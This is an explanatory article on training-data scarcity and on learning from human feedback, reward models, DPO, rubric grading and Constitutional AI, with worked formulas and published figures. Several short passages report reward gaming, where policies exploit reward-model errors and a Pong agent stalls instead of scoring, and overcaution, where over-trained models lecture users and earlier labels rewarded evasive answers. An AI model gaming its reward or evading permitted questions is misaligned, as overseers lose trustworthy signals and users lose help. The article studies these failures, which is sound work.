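# Human feedback and self-play as substitutes for scarce training text

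## Why training text may run short and what else a model can learn from

A large language model is a neural network that writes text, including computer code and mathematics. It first learns from human-written text such as web pages, books, articles, forum posts and software. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and the largest training sets have grown far faster than people produce new text. The supply of public text is finite, so researchers have looked for other sources a model can learn from. One is human judgement. People compare or grade a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Another is self-play, in which a model competes with itself or sets itself problems and learns from the results.

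### From tokens to rewards

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model reads trillions of tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside the network, to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

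The usual measure of success is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. The loss for a whole test text is the average over all its tokens, and the model should not have trained on that text.

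A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as answering a question or finishing a job. Post-training is all the training that comes later, whether the model learns from demonstrations, ratings or rewards. Much of it is reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

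Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25. The procedure raises the probability of the tokens in the two right attempts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six, in proportion to each attempt's distance from the average (0.75 for right attempts and 0.25 for wrong ones). If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A pass-or-fail mark also carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas pretraining provides a training signal at every token.

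### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The web's text can't be counted directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the number of pages by the average amount of text per page. Using Google's index as a guide, they put the indexed web at about 250 billion pages. Samples from Common Crawl, an open archive of scraped pages, gave about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At about 4 bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. Each of these figures is uncertain, and the number of pages could be as high as 1,200 billion, so they simulated the product over the whole range and got a median of 510 trillion tokens.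 Much of that text is of poor quality. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without much harm to the model. They then multiplied the usable amount by three to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once.

The 300 trillion figure therefore counts useful reading, including repeated passes over the same text, so adding more for repetition would count it twice. Distinct usable text is roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. The estimate also leaves out private messages, which the researchers thought legal trouble and scattered ownership would keep out of large-scale training. A separate calculation from the number of internet users, which includes pages that search engines do not reach, gave about 3,100 trillion tokens before any filtering, and the researchers treat that as an upper bound.

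The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they reach the stock of 300 trillion in just under four years, so the projection's median date is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The date also depends on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. A fixed amount of computation produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers "overtrain", using more text on a smaller model so that it is cheaper to run afterwards. With fivefold overtraining, the stock lasts until 2027. With hundredfold overtraining, it would have lasted only until 2025. Patel and Han (2026) estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that today's frontier models are overtrained by up to a hundredfold.

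These dates are uncertain. The same team's 2022 version projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The team later revised that projection because of two findings. Carefully filtered web text can work better than curated books and papers, which increased the estimated stock about fivefold, and repeating text in training does less harm than people had thought, which increased it by another factor of two to five.

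The work on repetition came from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained models on the same text for many passes and fitted a formula for what the repeats were worth:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have taught the model as much. The fitted constant R\* was about 15.4. With that value, four passes over a text are worth about 3.7 times its length in fresh text, so the repeats are almost as useful as new text. Ten passes are worth about 7.8 times its length and forty about 15 times, close to the ceiling of 16. Epoch stopped at five because pursuing the last gains would waste a great deal of computation.

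Later evidence also counts against heavy repetition. Patel and Han cite a 2026 result that developers do worse when they filter text so strictly that they must make dozens of passes over what remains than when they use a larger, lower-quality collection. Repetition also provides only a one-time gain. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold gain covers less than two years of growth.

### Why a bigger model cannot make up the difference

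If text stops growing, a developer can still add parameters. How far that goes depends on a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced a model called Chinchilla at the company DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because human writing is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a model that is too small, and B/D^b is the penalty for too little text. Because the last term does not contain N, adding parameters can shrink the middle term toward zero but cannot reduce the last one.

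Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from the original paper's charts and refitted the constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The results below use these constants, Epoch's 300 trillion tokens, and a starting point of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
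| 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 0.0125 | 0.0105 | 0.0230 |
| 150 trillion | 300 trillion | 0.0056 | 0.0105 | 0.0161 |
| 1,500 trillion | 300 trillion | 0.0025 | 0.0105 | 0.0130 |
| no limit | 300 trillion | 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| 150 trillion | 3,000 trillion | 0.0056 | 0.0045 | 0.0101 |

With the text held fixed, an infinitely large model performs slightly worse than one only ten times the original size that is trained on ten times as much text. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the model in that last row takes a hundred times as much computation to train as the one in the first. Villalobos and colleagues reached the same result with their own toy model, in which adding parameters alone yields the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of balanced scaling before the gains level off.

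These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the original experiments, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as in the first row. The formula also assumes that the quality of the text is fixed, but better text changes the constants, which matters a good deal.

### Pretraining in late 2026

The forecast window has opened, and pretraining loss has been falling faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156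 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Anthropic answered with its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported losses of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, and, in 2026, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased internal model from November. The two companies' losses can't be compared directly because they test on different text. Both curves steepen in 2026, though Anthropic's does so less clearly.

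It is unclear why they steepen. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, but calls this a hypothesis to beat that may not be true. The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens partway through the series. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact in the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A loss curve cannot show whether an improvement came from fresh text, synthetic text, better filtering or better network design, but this one does rule out the simple explanation that the text ran out and pretraining stopped.

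Patel and Han measured the role of text more directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published body of training text. They then trained small models on the combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

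Most of the twelvefold gain probably came from which text the model read, rather than how much text was available. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations (FLOP). At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size reads only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion already in the 2019 collection. Patel and Han warn that the effect may shrink in large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text, and that better designs have helped mainly by making huge training runs possible at all. They did not test synthetic data. If it proves a poor substitute, they write, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they see no active reason to expect that.

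Much recent progress does not show up in pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but 机器之心 gives their scores as 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining, with a loss of 0.876, but this raised its score to only 137, 10 points above GPT-4o. What happened to o3 after pretraining raised its score 22 points above GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

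Some of the improvement may not come from learning more. METR researchers suggest, according to Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark results while the loss barely changes. The pattern extends beyond one company. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the overall open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

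### The dispute of 2023

In late 2023, before these reasoning models existed, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the argument over data as a debate between two invented characters, a sceptic and a believer (*Will scaling work?*, 2023).

The sceptic estimates, by rough extrapolation, that an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP to train, and that a balanced run of that size would need about 100,000 times more text than seemed available. Repeating text, adding images and improving algorithms each help once, while the need for data keeps growing. That leaves only self-play or synthetic data, and the sceptic sees two obstacles. The first is evaluation, because a Go program can check whether it won, but there is no such test for a new piece of reasoning. The second is computation, because searching through possible thoughts should take far more of it than searching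 through moves on a board. He adds that nobody had yet shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities; it had only brought out or suppressed existing ones.

The believer replies that models got this far with a crude objective and mostly irrelevant web pages, so getting better data could well be easy too. His best argument is that once a model succeeds at a hard task one time in a hundred, reinforcement learning can reward those successes. The success rate climbs to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and the model moves on to harder tasks. The model can judge its own work imperfectly, as long as it is better at judging than at producing. Patel gave a 70% probability to the view that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would reach human-level general AI by 2040, and 30% to the sceptic's view.

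Three years on, the sceptic's arithmetic has held up worst of his arguments, because the 10^35 FLOP he thought necessary looks far too high. Models now solve open problems in mathematics, and 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, under a billionth of the sceptic's figure. A balanced run of 10^35 FLOP would still need about 6 × 10^17 tokens, which is about 2,000 times Epoch's later estimate of the stock and far more than repetition could cover. The sceptic's point about evaluation has held up much better, as has the question of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or uncovers them.

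Part of the disagreement comes from treating all data as the same kind of thing. A model that is short of text may lack facts about the world that it cannot work out for itself. Practising arithmetic, for example, will not teach it how much rain fell in Lima last year. Human raters know many such facts but convey very little information with each judgement. A model that only plays against itself has no source for these facts, and models that train on their own unfiltered text tend to get worse. A proof checker or a set of software tests does add information, but only about whether a particular proof holds or a particular program runs.

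Training text often already contains the information a model needs, but pretraining doesn't focus on it. Pretraining gives a token in a shop listing the same weight as a token in a proof, which is the believer's complaint about irrelevant web pages. Filtering helps by removing less useful text. Ratings and rewards help further because they score the behaviour developers want, and they can improve that behaviour greatly even if the pretraining loss doesn't change.

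Text also supplies exercises, and these can run out while the web still holds plenty of text the model has not read. Once a model solves every problem in a collection, all its attempts get equal scores and it learns nothing more from them. Self-play could in principle provide endless new problems, each at about the difficulty where the model sometimes succeeds. It would still need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The rules provide this in Go, but there is no equivalent for a history essay.

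## How human ratings become a training signal

A competent reader can usually tell whether a history essay is good, though no rule settles it. Developers can turn that judgement into training by having people write example answers, pick the better of two answers, or write criteria that a model then uses to grade answers. These methods differ in the data they produce and in how much training an hour of human work can guide.

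### Demonstrations

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. A contractor sees a prompt, such as a request for a short story about a wise frog, and writes a good response. The developer then trains the model to predict the response text that follows the prompt, using the same method as in pretraining. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

A demonstration therefore provides a training signal at every token, but it is still human text that people have to write to order. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method as the first step in turning GPT-3, a pretrained model, into an assistant called InstructGPT. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for prompts that contractors had made up and 88 for prompts from customers. Together they come to about 620,000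 tokens, roughly the length of five novels, while pretraining sets now contain trillions. OpenAI trained the model on them for 16 passes. Its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but further passes still improved the ratings people gave its answers.

People can only demonstrate what they can do themselves, but judging an answer is often easier than writing one. An example of a good answer also doesn't directly show which bad answers to avoid.

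### Comparisons and the reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A person may recognise good movement in a many-jointed robot without being able to steer it. The researchers hid the game score from the learning program. Instead, a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Most comparisons took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. They stored both clips and the choice in a database, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip and leaving out pairs the person could not compare.

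A second neural network, the reward model, then learned to give each clip a number, its reward, so that the numbers predicted the choices. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal rewards, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. If A's reward is higher by 1, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

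To fit the reward model, the training procedure minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

r_w is the reward of the response the rater preferred, and r_l is the reward of the other one. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the rater also chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with an adjustment 2.7 times as large. Raters also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random, which kept a single odd answer from distorting the rewards.

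With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. Some players matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

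*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) extended the method to text. Raters picked the best of four continuations or summaries, and they often disagreed. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with the hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random picking would give 25% agreement.

### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

Once the reward model works, it takes the rater's place and scores the responses that the policy, meaning the model in training, writes during reinforcement learning. Training on the score alone goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and the policy will find its mistakes (overoptimization). So developers maximise the average of

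r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y the response. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning began. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the KL divergence, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT. Suppose training has made every token of a 100-token response 10% more probable than it was in the frozen copy. The logarithm of the probability ratio is 100 × ln 1.1, or about 9.5, and multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.19. The shift is worthwhile only if the response earns at least 0.19 more reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and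 it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and their rewards differ by 1, the better answer ends up with a probability of 73% when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

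The formula multiplies probabilities that the model already had. A reward can make a rare answer common, but an answer that the frozen copy would almost never write starts with a probability near zero, so the policy is unlikely to produce it during training and be rewarded for it. Pretraining and demonstrations therefore still determine which answers the reward can make more common.

### InstructGPT

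OpenAI combined these pieces for general-purpose text in InstructGPT. It used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Most of the prompts for the ranked answers came from customers trying earlier versions of the model.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written response |
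| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompt |

Ranking produced many comparisons from one reading. Four ranked responses contain six pairs and nine contain 36, so the training set held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt at once.

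The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none agreed 77.3% of the time. In a test that split the raters into five groups and left one group out of training, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, which is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

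Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took under 2% of the computation OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

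GPT-3 only continued text, and a list of further questions is a good continuation of a question. The small model had learned what the customer wanted, but it hadn't learned more about the world. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. The result therefore doesn't show that 33,000 rankings can replace 99% of a model's parameters. The main test also used prompts written for InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, although the results barely changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

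Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and a larger KL penalty did not fully fix this. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back in worked better, so this stage still worked best with existing human writing even though it needed no new writing. The mix used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated, and some of the losses remained.

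### How far a set of ratings can reach

Once fitted to human ratings, a reward model can score any number of new responses without a person having to read them, so the ratings guide training on far more responses than people rated. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and they estimated that their method reduced the amount of feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand.

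Each reinforcement learning run for InstructGPT generated 256,000 responses, all scored by the reward model rather than by people. Contractors had already ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 responses to build that model, so a single run scored about as many responses as people had ranked. OpenAI got more from those rankings by reusing the reward model. It trained policies of three sizes, each with and without the pretraining mix, which makes about 1.5 million scored responses, or 5 to 12 for every one that a person had ranked. OpenAI also used the reward model to pick the best versions of the rival models in its tests.

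The method sets no limit on that ratio, but in practice it is limited because the policy changes as it trains, and its responses move away from the ones people rated. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, one Pong-playing agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volleys endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped because raters then saw the new behaviour. The InstructGPT procedure also allows developers to collect new comparisons on the latest policy, train a new reward model and then train the policy again. However, most of OpenAI's comparisons came from policies that had learned only from demonstrations.

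The extra scores also add no information about what people want. There are 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. All 33,207 rankings together carry at most about 613,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes, the size of a plain-text file of about 13,000 words.

Human comparisons can change a model so much, despite containing so little information, because the reward model starts as a pretrained language model. OpenAI made one by replacing a language model's final layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with a layer that gives a single number. Pretraining had already taught the network to represent differences in tone, relevance and accuracy, so the comparisons mainly had to teach it which of these differences raters cared about.

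This would also explain why the training carried over to material that the raters rarely worked on. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated this with selected examples but did not measure it.

### Direct preference optimization

The pipeline so far needs a reward model, a policy, a frozen copy of that policy and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

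r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and its frozen copy:

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

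At the start, the policy and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that the rater prefers y_w is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the gap becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the predicted chance rises to 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest updates. A simpler version of the method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

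In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of a text, and it did as well or better on summaries and short dialogues. But it omits the multiplying step, because the policy writes no new responses during training and every update comes from a pair that somebody has already compared. The finished policy implies a reward for any response, by the formula above, but basic DPO doesn't use it.

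### Rubrics

A comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. With a rubric, an expert lists in advance what a good answer to the prompt must include, which errors it must avoid, and how many points each item is worth. The developer stores this list with the prompt. During training, a judging model checks each response against each item, and the total score becomes the reward.

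The best-known collection, OpenAI's HealthBench, began as a test. It was released in 2025 and holds 5,000 health conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it. They wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to the comparison of medical benchmarks in *ClinConsensus* (2026). *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces one of the prompts, in which an emergency physician who is seeing about 15 cardiac arrests a month in her unit asks for the current guidance on compression depth, drug timing and airway management. The rubric for this prompt has ten criteria.

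Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful or misleading content. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

score = (points for every criterion the response meets, penalties included) / (all the positive points available)

In an invented rubric, three good items are worth 10, 7 and 5 points and one dangerous error is worth −8. A response that includes the first and third items but also makes the error scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 22, or 0.32. A response that makes the error and includes nothing useful scores −0.36. The grader in OpenAI's release is a model based on GPT-4.1, as TechRound reports, so the doctors' work ends once they have written the criteria.

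Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI turned this kind of grading into a training method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by having it write 16 responses to each prompt. A judging model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses against the rubric, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average, as with repeated attempts at a mathematics problem. They tried two ways of scoring. In one, the judge marked each rubric item as met or not, and a fixed formula added up the weights of the items met. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better, though it is harder to see how the judge arrived at it.

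One of their experiments sets rubrics against imitation of expert answers. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, with no reference answer | 32.0% |
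| Doctor-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation came last by a wide margin, even though expert answers give the model far more tokens to learn from than any score does. The test somewhat favours rubric training because it grades answers the same way the training did. But in a separate experiment, rubric training also beat training on the judge's unguided scores by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with no rubric.

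The last three rows suggest that the expert contributes medical knowledge, and that it matters less whether this knowledge comes as criteria or as an answer. A model given a good answer to work from could write rubrics as useful as the doctors' own. Without one, its rubrics were only 0.3 points better than showing the judge a reference answer.

A rubric can grade any number of responses to the prompt it was written for but is little use for other prompts, whereas a reward model can score answers to questions that no rater has seen. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", but it did worse because it missed what mattered for each prompt. Each new prompt therefore needs its own rubric, which is a strong reason to let models write them.

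Much of the 2026 work is about how much of the rubric writing to leave to models. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revised rubrics that a model had drafted. Training on the revised versions gave 22.9 and 51.0 on two HealthBench measures, against 21.2 and 46.9 for the drafts, so the physicians' revisions still helped. In *Rubricon* (2026), from October, a model writes and refines the rubrics for 1,204 training prompts, and expert-written rubrics serve only to test the result on 500 others. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) recovers criteria from old comparisons, for models that work with images as well as text. For each stored pair, a model proposes five rubrics that might explain the rater's choice, and a check then tests whether a rubric leads to the same choice.

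The judge also needs to be reliable. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on human grading, which found that graders interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on a general impression. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade the same sample answers, and a smaller judge is trained to reproduce their median grade before it assigns any rewards. Overoptimization is a risk here too, as the title of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) indicates.

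Rubrics can also work alongside automatic checks. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a rubric whose only item is "the final answer is correct" is the same as the pass-or-fail reward for mathematics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. For agents that search the web and write reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases half the reward on the rubric and the rest on format, citations and use of the search tool.

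### Written principles in place of the rater

A more radical step is to write one short list of principles for all prompts and have a model compare the responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this method to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers, without any human labels of harm. People supplied 16 principles, including one to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

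The first stage produces demonstrations. A model that has learned only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then follows one instruction to criticise its answer, based on one of the principles, and another to rewrite it. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with samples of helpful answers.

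In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to a prompt, and a separate feedback model compared them. The feedback model saw both responses and a randomly chosen principle as a multiple-choice question with options A and B, and the researchers stored the probability it gave each option. If it gave A a probability of 0.8, the reward model learned to predict 0.8, which worked much better than training it to treat A as the certain winner. The rest of the pipeline was the usual reward model and reinforcement learning. The reward model trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so human raters still supplied over 40% of the data.

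Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels of harm. Part of that gap may come from a change in instructions. The older human labels had tended to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Too much training also made the model lecture people or add stock phrases telling them that they were valued and cared for.

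Sixteen sentences cannot fully describe what is harmful, but the feedback model could apply them because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about harm, manners and the law. AI feedback thus replaces the rater's time by reusing what the model learned from its pretraining text, and it should work best where that text already contains the needed judgement.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. It improved on a model trained on demonstrations even when the feedback came from the same model that was about to be trained. Having the feedback model score answers directly during training, without a separate reward model, worked better still. The usual objection is that AI feedback can be biased. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human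 Feedback* (2026), describes the method as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with an AI's estimate of it, so any consistent error in the estimate passes into the policy. One remedy it discusses is to combine many AI labels with a small number of careful human ones.

Anthropic still trains its models this way, in a more elaborate form. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document, also called a constitution, that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and responses that fit it, and to rank possible responses, and that all of this can be used to train later versions of Claude.

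## What additional ratings buy

The rankings used to train InstructGPT held at most 77 kilobytes of information, yet they changed the model a great deal. More rankings would not necessarily have changed it proportionally more. Researchers have studied the effect of additional ratings by calculating how much information each one holds, and by measuring how much a model improves as they add ratings, prompts or responses.

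### Bits per rating and bits per token

A message carries more information the less its receiver expected it. If it had probability p, it carries −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a coin toss and 6.6 bits for an event with one chance in a hundred. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so on average it carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rater will prefer response A. The average is never more than one bit, and it reaches one bit only when p is a half. The same formula applies to a pass-or-fail mark, with the solve rate (the share of attempts that succeed) as p.

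Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compares how many bits per sample a model learns about a one-token answer from pretraining and from right-or-wrong marks. In pretraining, the model reads "The sky is", then sees the right answer, "blue", and learns −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had given to "blue". In reinforcement learning, it guesses the answer and learns only whether the guess was right.

| Chance that the model answers correctly | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail mark |
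|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The mark carries more information once the model is right over half the time, but Dwarkesh Patel thinks this advantage comes too late to matter much. Scaling laws suggest that going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computation as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A model that starts from nothing would therefore spend most of its training in the upper rows of the table, where training is also erratic. At a solve rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and give the model nothing to learn from, while the occasional success causes a sudden large adjustment. Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty, and some self-play methods also target them.

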